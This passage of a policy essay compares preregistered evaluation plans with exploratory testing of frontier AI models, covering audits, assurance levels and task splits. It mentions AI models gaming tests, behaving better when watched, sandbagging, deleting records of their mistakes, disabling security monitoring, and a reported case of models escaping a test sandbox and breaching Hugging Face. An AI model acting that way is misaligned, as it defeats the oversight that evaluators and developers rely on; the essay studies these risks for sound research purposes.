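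That gap is too large to credit to advance planning alone. Ordinary journals tend to reject papers with negative results, and registered reports remove that filter too. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Psychologists compared 193 studies that were preregistered, but had no journal's promise of publication, with 193 similar unregistered studies. The share of positive results was nearly the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed, though careful researchers may just be more likely to preregister.

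A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, while a developer testing an AI system for a dangerous capability usually hopes not to find one. If registration works in AI as it seems to have worked in medicine, it should therefore lead to more reports of worrying results. Nobody has yet compared enough registered and unregistered AI evaluations to check.

### What a registered AI evaluation would contain

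*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed protocol proposed for AI. The group includes Patricia Paskov, who described developers' testing to NPR, and two staff members of the European Commission's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases, in which evaluators define their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan, collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Before collecting any data, they register the plan in a repository that records the date. At the end, they file a report that explains every departure from the plan. They may return to an earlier phase whenever they need to, as long as they document the change.

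Evaluators following the protocol record why they chose a method, what they assume about the system and how they will measure uncertainty. Carro and colleagues complain that developers rarely explain in their system cards why they report some benchmarks and not others, or disclose whether they ran tests that they left out. A registered list of planned tests would let readers notice when one goes unreported.

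Thomas and colleagues offer a shorter template for experiments that use language models. It asks for exact prompts and settings, a rule for invalid outputs, and a description of eligible models precise enough for an outsider to apply. Together, the two documents suggest what a registration for the hacking test might add to the simple plan:

| Item | Possible entry for the hacking test |
|---|---|
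| Eligible model | The first version that the developer nominates for release after the registration date, tested without its safeguards |
| Set-ups | Five named harnesses; the report gives all five scores and applies the threshold to the highest |
| Failed runs | If the target machine crashes, one rerun with identical settings; a second crash counts as an unsolved task |
| Exclusions | A task drops out only if two people who have not seen the results agree that it is faulty |
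| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval around each score |
| Other analyses | Allowed, under the heading "exploratory" |

With these entries, the evaluators can still search for a strong set-up, but they state how many set-ups they will try and which score will count. A reader can then work out the chance of a false alarm, and the developer can choose a threshold that allows for it. For a score of 18 out of 40 tasks, the confidence interval would run from about 31% to 60%.

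PREP-Eval does not cover in detail how to turn a result into a decision about release. Evaluators could therefore follow the protocol without specifying what score should delay a model's release. Gekker and colleagues, who build cybersecurity evaluations at Pattern Labs, would start from that decision. They ask who will use the result and for what, then work out which capability would make a critical difference to an attacker and at what level it becomes dangerous. They want experts to agree on the threshold during the design phase rather than debate it during the evaluation. Disagreements do less harm then, presumably because nobody yet knows which threshold would allow the model's release.

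The protocol has had little testing. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, including an attempt to make GPT-3 produce false statements, but five are existing studies rewritten to fit the format and the sixth is hypothetical. But they cite a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that it used pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

### A registered trial with novices in a biology laboratory

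A large trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows how registration can work in AI safety. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps needed to make a virus.

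The researchers registered the trial before participants began. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) did this, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped on the measure chosen in advance.

Hong and colleagues describe several changes made along the way:

| Change | When |
|---|---|
| Added an easier pass mark so that more participants could move on from the first task | Day 2 |
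| Lowered the amount of DNA needed for an intermediate mark | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| Cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original level | After the trial, before unblinding |
| Replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers | Before unblinding |
| Combined all five tasks in a new statistical model | After the main results |

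The researchers lowered the virus threshold, which was part of the primary outcome, after the trial. In most studies, such a change would look suspicious. They explain that participants had received too little material to reach the original level. They knew that few people had succeeded, but not which group would gain from a lower threshold, so they could hardly have used the change to favour one side. They also filed a separate, detailed analysis plan before unblinding, when the analysts learn which participants belonged to which group. AI evaluators could use the same safeguard by having people settle scoring disputes without knowing which model produced the output.

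The last change deserves less weight. In the new model, AI access appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Hong and colleagues label this estimate post hoc, meaning that they chose the analysis after seeing results. The paper's summary nevertheless concludes that AI was associated with "a modest performance benefit". Because the paper identifies the registered outcome, readers can see that this conclusion rests mainly on analyses the researchers had not planned.

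Active Site's own announcement, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also puts the null result first. It then reports that the AI group did better at 16 out of 17 steps, whereas the paper gives 21 out of 22, probably because the two divide the same work into steps differently. Both counts favor the AI group, but the difference shows how much freedom researchers have when they don't fix an analysis beforehand.

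This record is useful partly because the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The registration and the later analysis plan are public, so a sceptic can check the paper against them.

### Weak tests, silent changes and leaked plans

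The same trial illustrates the most serious objection to registration, that it does not make a weak test strong. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but both groups did far worse. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless.

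This matters more in safety testing than in most of medicine. Someone who wants a reassuring result does not need to p-hack, because a small or poorly targeted test will often produce one. Designing a better test also involves trade-offs that a dated plan can't resolve. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with internet access may look up the solution to a hacking task, but that cutting off access makes the test less like a real attack.

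Carro and colleagues argue that registration can expose a poor design while there is still time to fix it, because writing the analysis plan first may reveal that there are too few data points or that no task measures an important ability. A useful plan would also state the smallest effect that would matter and the chance of detecting it. But *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) seems right to treat registration and similar reforms as necessary but not sufficient, since a field's results can replicate and still add up to little knowledge.

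Another objection is that researchers depart from their plans without saying so, and COMPare is the best evidence for it. But Goldacre and colleagues could find those departures only because the plans existed. The lesson for AI is more that someone has to check reports against plans. Checking each trial took the COMPare team between one and seven hours, and the team had no power to make journals correct anything. Most AI evaluation reports do not go through a journal. PREP-Eval leaves open who would receive and manage the registrations, so a regulator or customer that wanted to rely on them would have to arrange the checking itself.

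Publishing a plan may also spoil the test. A developer that knew the 40 hacking tasks in advance could train its model on them or, if it wanted a low score, train the model to fail them. Published tests for biological weapons could help people who want to build such weapons. PREP-Eval therefore allows private registration, in which evaluators give the plan to a trusted outsider or keep it hidden until the evaluation is over. They could also publish the general rules and withhold only the tasks.

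Evaluators can commit to a plan without relying on a third party to store it. They compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single word, and publish it with a date. When they later release the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the same. Evaluation Cards, a recent reporting format, mentions such hashes.

A seal, however, proves only that the plan existed on a certain date. The evaluators could have run the tests the day before. They could also seal five different plans and reveal only the one that suited the results, which would restore the choice among five set-ups. To prevent both, a registry would have to list every plan an evaluator files, including those it never opens, and the developer would have to confirm when the evaluator first had access to the model. Registering the plan before the model exists,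 as Thomas and colleagues propose, rules out testing the model first.

Hong and colleagues used a related method to assign people to groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a stream of random numbers, and the researchers registered in advance which moments in that stream would determine the assignment. The numbers were unpredictable, and anyone could check them afterwards. Once a developer has frozen its model, evaluators could use the same method to draw 40 tasks from a larger secret pool.

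Carro and colleagues reject the complaint that registration prevents exploration, because evaluators can still explore as long as they label what they did. But registration takes time, and much pre-release testing is purely exploratory and done on a very short timeline. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is a poor fit for work under either condition.

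## The case for exploratory evaluation that advises and does not certify

Many evaluators regard exploratory work as the core of testing a new model. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an unused system will fail, so a plan written beforehand will mostly cover the failures of earlier systems. They would therefore use their findings to advise, not to certify.

People who hold this position often treat three arguments as one: discovery requires freedom to follow leads, the science is too young for pass marks, and a pass mark would create false confidence. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

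### Discovery needs freedom to follow leads

Suppose a model deletes the records of its own mistakes in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but in one of every ten when it is about to run out of time. Evaluators who run 40 ordinary tasks chosen beforehand will miss this behaviour about 96% of the time (0.999^40). If they notice an odd remark about the deadline in one log and run the next 40 tasks under tight deadlines, the chance of missing it falls below 2% (0.9^40). They could not have put those 40 tasks in the original plan, because the reason for choosing them came from the log.

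Choosing a test after seeing results is also less of a statistical problem for exploratory work. Reporting only the best score from five set-ups distorts an estimate of how often a model succeeds. But completing a task conclusively shows that a model has at least that much ability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If 499 prompts fail and the 500th gets the model to write a working attack, the attack still works, and another team can check it.

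The evaluators cannot say how common the problem is. A rate of one in ten under artificial deadlines is not the rate customers would see, and measuring the rate for customers takes a separate test, planned in advance.

The companies that build the models recognise free probing as a distinct type of work. The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on outside assessments distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessments, in which they test the developer's safety claims by different methods. Robustness assessments include "open-ended assessment", where the assessors develop and select the methods themselves. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but that a model near or past one might benefit from both. It also concedes that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality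 and that qualified experts are scarce. The Forum's members have an interest in open-ended assessment, since a model cannot formally fail one with no agreed criterion.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a way to organise such work. Some of the institute's red-teamers test whether a model can help with defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model gets. In the institute's pilot system, automated tests take a few days, and worrying or surprising results trigger one to two weeks of manual work, including developing new attacks. A large jump in ability can trigger several more weeks of expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. The institute therefore chooses its next steps based on earlier results, although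 it drafts and approves much of each evaluation before it receives the model.

Evaluators would still need the freedom to explore if the science were better. The list of known failures would be longer, but the next model could still fail in a way that isn't on it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models learn from far more varied material than any person does, and may develop abilities that evaluators had thought implausible. Even in cybersecurity, a much older field, companies still pay people to attack their systems without a script.

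However, the argument only supports leaving procedures open, which is less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A team can write down beforehand what would count as a serious failure and still follow any lead it likes.

### The science is too young for pass marks

AISI has also made the best-known statement that evaluators should not certify models. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It offered its feedback without warranty of accuracy and took no responsibility for developers' release decisions. *Early lessons*, from the institute's first year, says this is because the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

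The institute changed its name in February 2025 but kept that passage on its website. It now describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments and supports AI companies' safety-related decisions. This description neither repeats the disclaimer nor claims any power to certify.

"Too nascent" implies that AISI objects only to certifying models now. In the same document, AISI calls a comprehensive set of clearly defined thresholds part of a "gold standard" for release decisions, and it eventually wants to define in advance which results would put a model above each threshold. Citing the institute as an opponent of advance criteria in general would therefore be a mistake.

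The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is similarly cautious. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST proposes a general framework without specific prescriptions because testing methods are changing quickly.

Researchers explained to NPR in September 2026 why the science is still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

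But they still saw some value in testing. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, ranked evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

These remarks all concern the weak link between a test result and a model's behaviour in the world. That is a problem for advisers as well as auditors, so it is not an argument against writing criteria down. If a score of 45% is weak evidence of what a model would do on a real company's network, it is just as weak in an advisory memo as in a formal opinion. But an adviser can explain how much weight each result deserves, whereas a pass mark reduces an uncertain measurement to a yes or a no.

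The science of evaluation has started to mature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the first guidance of its kind from a group of nine countries and the European Union, and AISI expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. But the harder questions remain open. According to AISI, attendees at a meeting of government institutes noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, and asked how flexible a template for outside evaluators' reports should be.

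This argument should therefore weaken over time, though probably faster for some evaluations than for others. Evaluators may soon agree on a pass mark for retrieving a file from a known type of machine. They are much further from agreeing on one for tests of whether a model would turn against its developer. Barnett and Thiergart find that the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring that.

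### A pass mark would create false confidence

A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. After a project called Naptime put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at 10% could have relied on the first result to release the model without them, and still have kept its promise.

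A pass mark also changes what developers try to achieve. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights highlighted a NIST draft that applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation. This rule of thumb holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Developers may tune a model to the benchmark, and the model itself may exploit loopholes in the scoring or behave better when it recognises a test.

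Evaluators can make it harder for developers to train for the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It also marks its material with traceable strings to detect leaks, and reports only overall scores so that developers cannot tell which tasks to train for. These precautions do not address failures that no task covers.

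The wording of a result also matters. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that AI companies call benchmarks and evaluations "standards" to legitimise their own expertise. A customer who reads that a model "meets the standard" may not realise that the company helped write it.

Better tests would not remove this danger and could increase it, because people would rely more on a pass and developers would gain more by training models to get one.

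However, withholding the pass mark may not prevent false confidence. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that buyers may at first have found the creation of AISI reassuring, even though the organisation that deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves. This is one magazine's impression, not a survey, but it is plausible that readers would overlook a disclaimer. A developer can also quote the most favourable line from a long advisory report, which is harder to do with a plain "fail". Accountants partly address this problem in agreed-upon procedures by stating in the report that they give no opinion.

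The danger is greatest when a pass means "safe". The 50% threshold in the hypothetical hacking test is only meant to trigger stronger safeguards, so a developer can keep it without treating a score of 45% as reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart, among the strongest critics of relying on evaluations, accept that results can mark the latest point at which a developer must act.

### The software testing dispute of 2014

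Software testers have already argued over how far a standard should direct their work. The first three parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard for software testing, came out in 2013 and covered concepts, processes and documentation. In August 2014 James Christie, a testing consultant and former auditor, criticised the standard at a conference in New York. Iain McCowatt then started a petition through the International Society for Software Testing. Hundreds of testers signed it, asking the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to withdraw the three parts and suspend work on publishing the next two.

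The critics saw testing as a skilled investigation in which the tester learns about a program and designs the next test at the same time. They feared that a standard process would reward people for producing documents instead of finding bugs. They did not trust assurances that the standard was voluntary, because clients could require it in contracts. They also argued that ISO's own rules require consensus, meaning no sustained opposition from important interests, and that the petition showed there was no consensus.

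Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied that nobody had to use the standard and that organisations could adapt it to their projects. The standard also allowed exploratory testing. An organisation that left out some requirements could still claim "tailored" conformance if it justified the omissions.

ISO did not withdraw any part of the series. It published the two remaining parts in 2015 and 2016 and later revised the earlier ones, and testers continued to do exploratory work. The series has since become relevant to AI evaluation. The AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of AI standards, lists an ISO/IEC specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems that leaves details of testing methods to documents such as the 29119 series. The specification gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system.

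The precedent is mainly relevant to testers' freedom to follow leads, since 29119 prescribes processes and records, not pass marks. It suggests that exploratory testing can survive alongside a formal standard, particularly one that lets testers depart from it for a stated reason. The critics' concern about contracts is harder to dismiss, and the White House accord, also voluntary for now, could raise it too.

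### Analytic autonomy under AEF-1

Freedom to explore is worth little if the developer decides where the evaluators may look. The AI Evaluator Forum addresses this in AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Staff from METR helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions:

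- Evaluators can put questions of their own choosing to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- They have enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests.
- They have enough time for a thorough assessment.
- They have "analytic autonomy", meaning control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it applies analytic autonomy by choosing its methods and controlling the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

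An evaluator who has to use the developer's criteria loses much of this independence, even if nobody interferes with the testing. Suppose the contract for the hacking test allowed the evaluators to report only whether the model solved 20 of the 40 tasks. If it solved 18, they could accurately report that it fell short, but they could not tell readers that it had switched off security monitoring. The developer would have shaped the conclusion before testing began. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the wider problem at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

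The same dependence can arise between evaluators. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's government institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's staff had translated the test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models or had the authority to order further runs. They relied on public documents, so Kenya may have had more influence than they could see.

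Analytic autonomy concerns who sets the criteria, so SecureBio could write and register its own pass mark a month before receiving a model and still satisfy this condition. AEF-1 is therefore compatible with pre-specification by the evaluator but fits poorly with an attestation engagement in which the developer supplies the criteria. Accountants would answer that practitioners remain independent because they are free to reject unsuitable criteria. But in the first audits under the Digital Services Act, EY adopted Facebook's own definitions, which suggests that practitioners may not use that freedom.

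Commercial pressure can also undermine evaluators' formal autonomy. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Large assessors can have commercial ties too. Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

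### The objection that advice binds no one

Even a fully independent adviser can be ignored. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the UK's approach did not provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for legal powers to replace voluntary arrangements.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues have since measured how often companies publicly act on outside findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, they collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

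| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met predefined criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Companies responded in this way to only 25 of the 179 findings. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

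The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored the findings, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly or fail to credit the evaluator, and the study would count either as no response. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent action. Their figures also combine reports from very different sources, so the rate could be higher or lower for evaluators a developer had invited to test a model.

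The study supports the objection, but it did not compare advice with certification, so it does not show that certification would work better. The advisers' problem seems to be that companies have no duty to respond. Casper and colleagues looked at oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. None of these mechanisms requires anyone to predict what an evaluation will find. A rule could require companies to answer every serious finding in public, including any that no plan had mentioned.

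### Assessors inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose a way to give evaluators more freedom and more influence. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get much the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as employees, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, and propose that assessors cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend.

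Two early examples show that free investigation can find unknown problems, but that practical limits can easily restrict it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

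Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to run continuously, so that evaluators can pursue new concerns and check whether fixes still work. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request for more. The developer may worry that such access would expose trade secrets, create legal risk and take up staff time. The proposal therefore allows for vetting and supervising evaluators and limiting what they may take off the premises.

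The proposal also partly addresses the problem of ignored advice. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress.

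These are recommendations, and Casper helped to write both this proposal and the Belfer study, so the two don't independently support the same remedy. The developer would still choose which advice to take. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body if other mechanisms fail, but only as embedded assessments mature. Until then, a developer that rejected a recommendation would face pressure from its board and from readers of the next quarterly report, but no outside body could overrule it.

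## The mixed position: fix the decision rule, leave the probing open

Some of the disagreement comes from treating an evaluation as a single activity. People who want criteria set in advance are mostly thinking of the score that decides a release, while people who want freedom are mostly thinking of the search for unknown failures. On the mixed view, evaluators can do both and publish both sets of results, as long as readers can tell them apart.

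In the invented hacking test, one part of the report would test a stated claim by comparing the score of 18 out of 40 with the 50% threshold. Another part would describe the switched-off security monitoring as a lead to investigate. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of government institutes agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation behind it.

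### What *Frontier AI Auditing* asks of auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest version of the mixed position. They propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information check AI developers' claims about safety and security. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes such audits.

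Their section on rigour makes four recommendations that do not obviously fit together:

- Each audit applies predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, security and sound risk management.
- Auditors can guard against bias by registering their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results.
- Auditors choose their own methods, including the criteria for success, and do not merely validate the company's approach.
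- Auditors can adjust the scope partway through, because important issues may only become apparent during the work.

Auditors can choose their own criteria and still fix them in advance, for example by registering a pass mark a month before testing. However, Brundage and colleagues also want criteria to be comparable across audits, and two developers' results would not be comparable if each auditor had chosen a different pass mark. A standards body could decide what developers have to show and let auditors decide how to measure it. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists, so for now auditors would have to write much of both the requirements and the methods for measuring them.

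The adjustable scope is harder to reconcile with registration, since a question that arises in the second week cannot be in the original plan. Adding a question does little harm if the auditors don't change the original result. They could report 18 out of 40 and then describe separate tests of whether the model disables monitoring. But if they drop tasks, or merge new ones into the old score, they may change whether the model reaches the threshold. It would be reasonable to let auditors add questions freely but remove them only for a published reason.

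The four recommendations fit together if the work follows this order:

1. Before anyone tests the model, the auditors settle the claim, the scoring rule, the threshold and the number of attempts, and the developer commits to an action. The auditors also set aside the tasks for the final test.
2. The auditors explore the model on other tasks, trying whatever prompts, tools and attacks they like.
3. They register the set-up they have chosen.
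4. They run that set-up on the reserved tasks and apply the threshold.
5. If they discover a new problem at any stage, they report it as exploratory. If they want to know how common it is, they write a new dated plan for that question.

The threshold belongs in step 1 because by step 3 the auditors have a good idea of how well the model performs, and could choose a threshold with the outcome in mind. They also have to choose the tasks early, since how demanding a 50% threshold is depends on how hard the tasks are. This order takes away some of the freedom that Brundage and colleagues want, because auditors can still set the criteria for success, but only before they start working with the model.

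### Four assurance levels and the conclusions they allow

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels differ mainly in how long the auditors work, how much access they have and how much they rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
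|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, and some confidential information about it | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release rule | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
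| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

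The levels describe confidence in the conclusion rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The lowest level shares the name "limited assurance" with the accountants' standard, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at that level would not qualify as an audit in some other fields.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

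The example conclusions show how much each level relies on earlier agreement. An auditor could reach the AAL-1 conclusion through exploratory work alone, although someone would have to define "reliably" and "novel". At AAL-2, the auditor can confirm that the company followed its release rule only if the company had written one. The examples for AAL-3 and AAL-4 refer to an agreed size and agreed limits. Deeper access makes a conclusion more trustworthy, but someone still has to set the criterion.

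### Exploring on some tasks and confirming on others

Step 4 depends on keeping the final tasks separate. A model with a true solve rate of 45% had about an 85% chance of reaching the threshold when evaluators reported the highest score from five equally good set-ups. If they instead use the five scores only to choose a set-up, then run it once on 40 fresh tasks, the chance drops back to 32%. That is the same as for a set-up chosen blindly, because luck on the earlier tasks does not carry over. If one set-up really is better, the evaluators still keep most of the benefit of trying all five.

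The international network's July 2026 guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, suggests dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for adjusting prompts and settings.
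- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final reported result only.

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The network calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

The split leaves few tasks for the final test when the full set is small. With 40 hacking tasks, the evaluation set would contain about ten. A model with a true solve rate of 45% would solve at least five of the ten about half the time, so the final result would be little better than a coin toss. If it solved exactly five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 76%. To keep 40 tasks for the final test, the evaluators would need 133 to 200 in total. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. Evaluators with few tasks might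 do better to reserve most of them for the final test and accept a less polished set-up.

The reserved tasks also have to differ in substance from the tuning tasks. If a tuning task and a reserved task share a security flaw, a prompt that hints at the flaw will help on both, and the reserved task will be a weak check.

Evaluators also hold tasks back to keep them out of models' training data, as the makers of a 600-question chemistry test did, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But evaluators can still tune their own harness on the hidden questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on data it keeps private, using the same metrics for everyone. This could help with both problems. But a developer that could submit many versions and see every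 score would gradually fit its model to the hidden data, so someone would have to limit attempts.

### Objectives first, elicitation afterwards

Official guidance divides the work in a similar way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The draft deals with benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

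According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the NIST AI 800-2 draft says evaluators should document what they are trying to measure and how people will use the results before they design the procedure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's design principles, which include "performance optimization", NIST's term for elicitation. The evaluation's objectives determine which kind of performance matters. The draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. An evaluator who decides this at the start cannot later switch from the highest of five scores to their average because the average looks better.

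International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes into more detail on elicitation. Evaluators define the ability they want to measure "precisely and in advance", but treat elicitation as an experiment in which they repeatedly adjust the set-up. They record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, as well as the settings they discarded.

The network holds that evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. The network also accepts that evaluators may need to refine the marking guide for open-ended answers after seeing some early ones. This exception could matter a great deal, because in the hacking test, giving half a point for partial progress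 would have been enough to reach the threshold. Evaluators could reduce this risk by refining the guide on the tuning set and freezing it before the final run.

The two documents are not independent evidence that this division is right, because the network built its guidance on the NIST draft. NIST (2026) has also said that the network's earlier consensus reflects much of NIST's own work.

The network also says little about decisions. It leaves out of scope the interpretation of results, red-teaming and most of what is special about testing AI agents, so a developer could follow the guidance carefully and still not have decided what score would delay a release. The glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it quite strictly. Evaluators review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model, but the network's procedure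 does not include this step. France's institute comes closer to a decision rule. Its advice, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is that evaluators should establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step.

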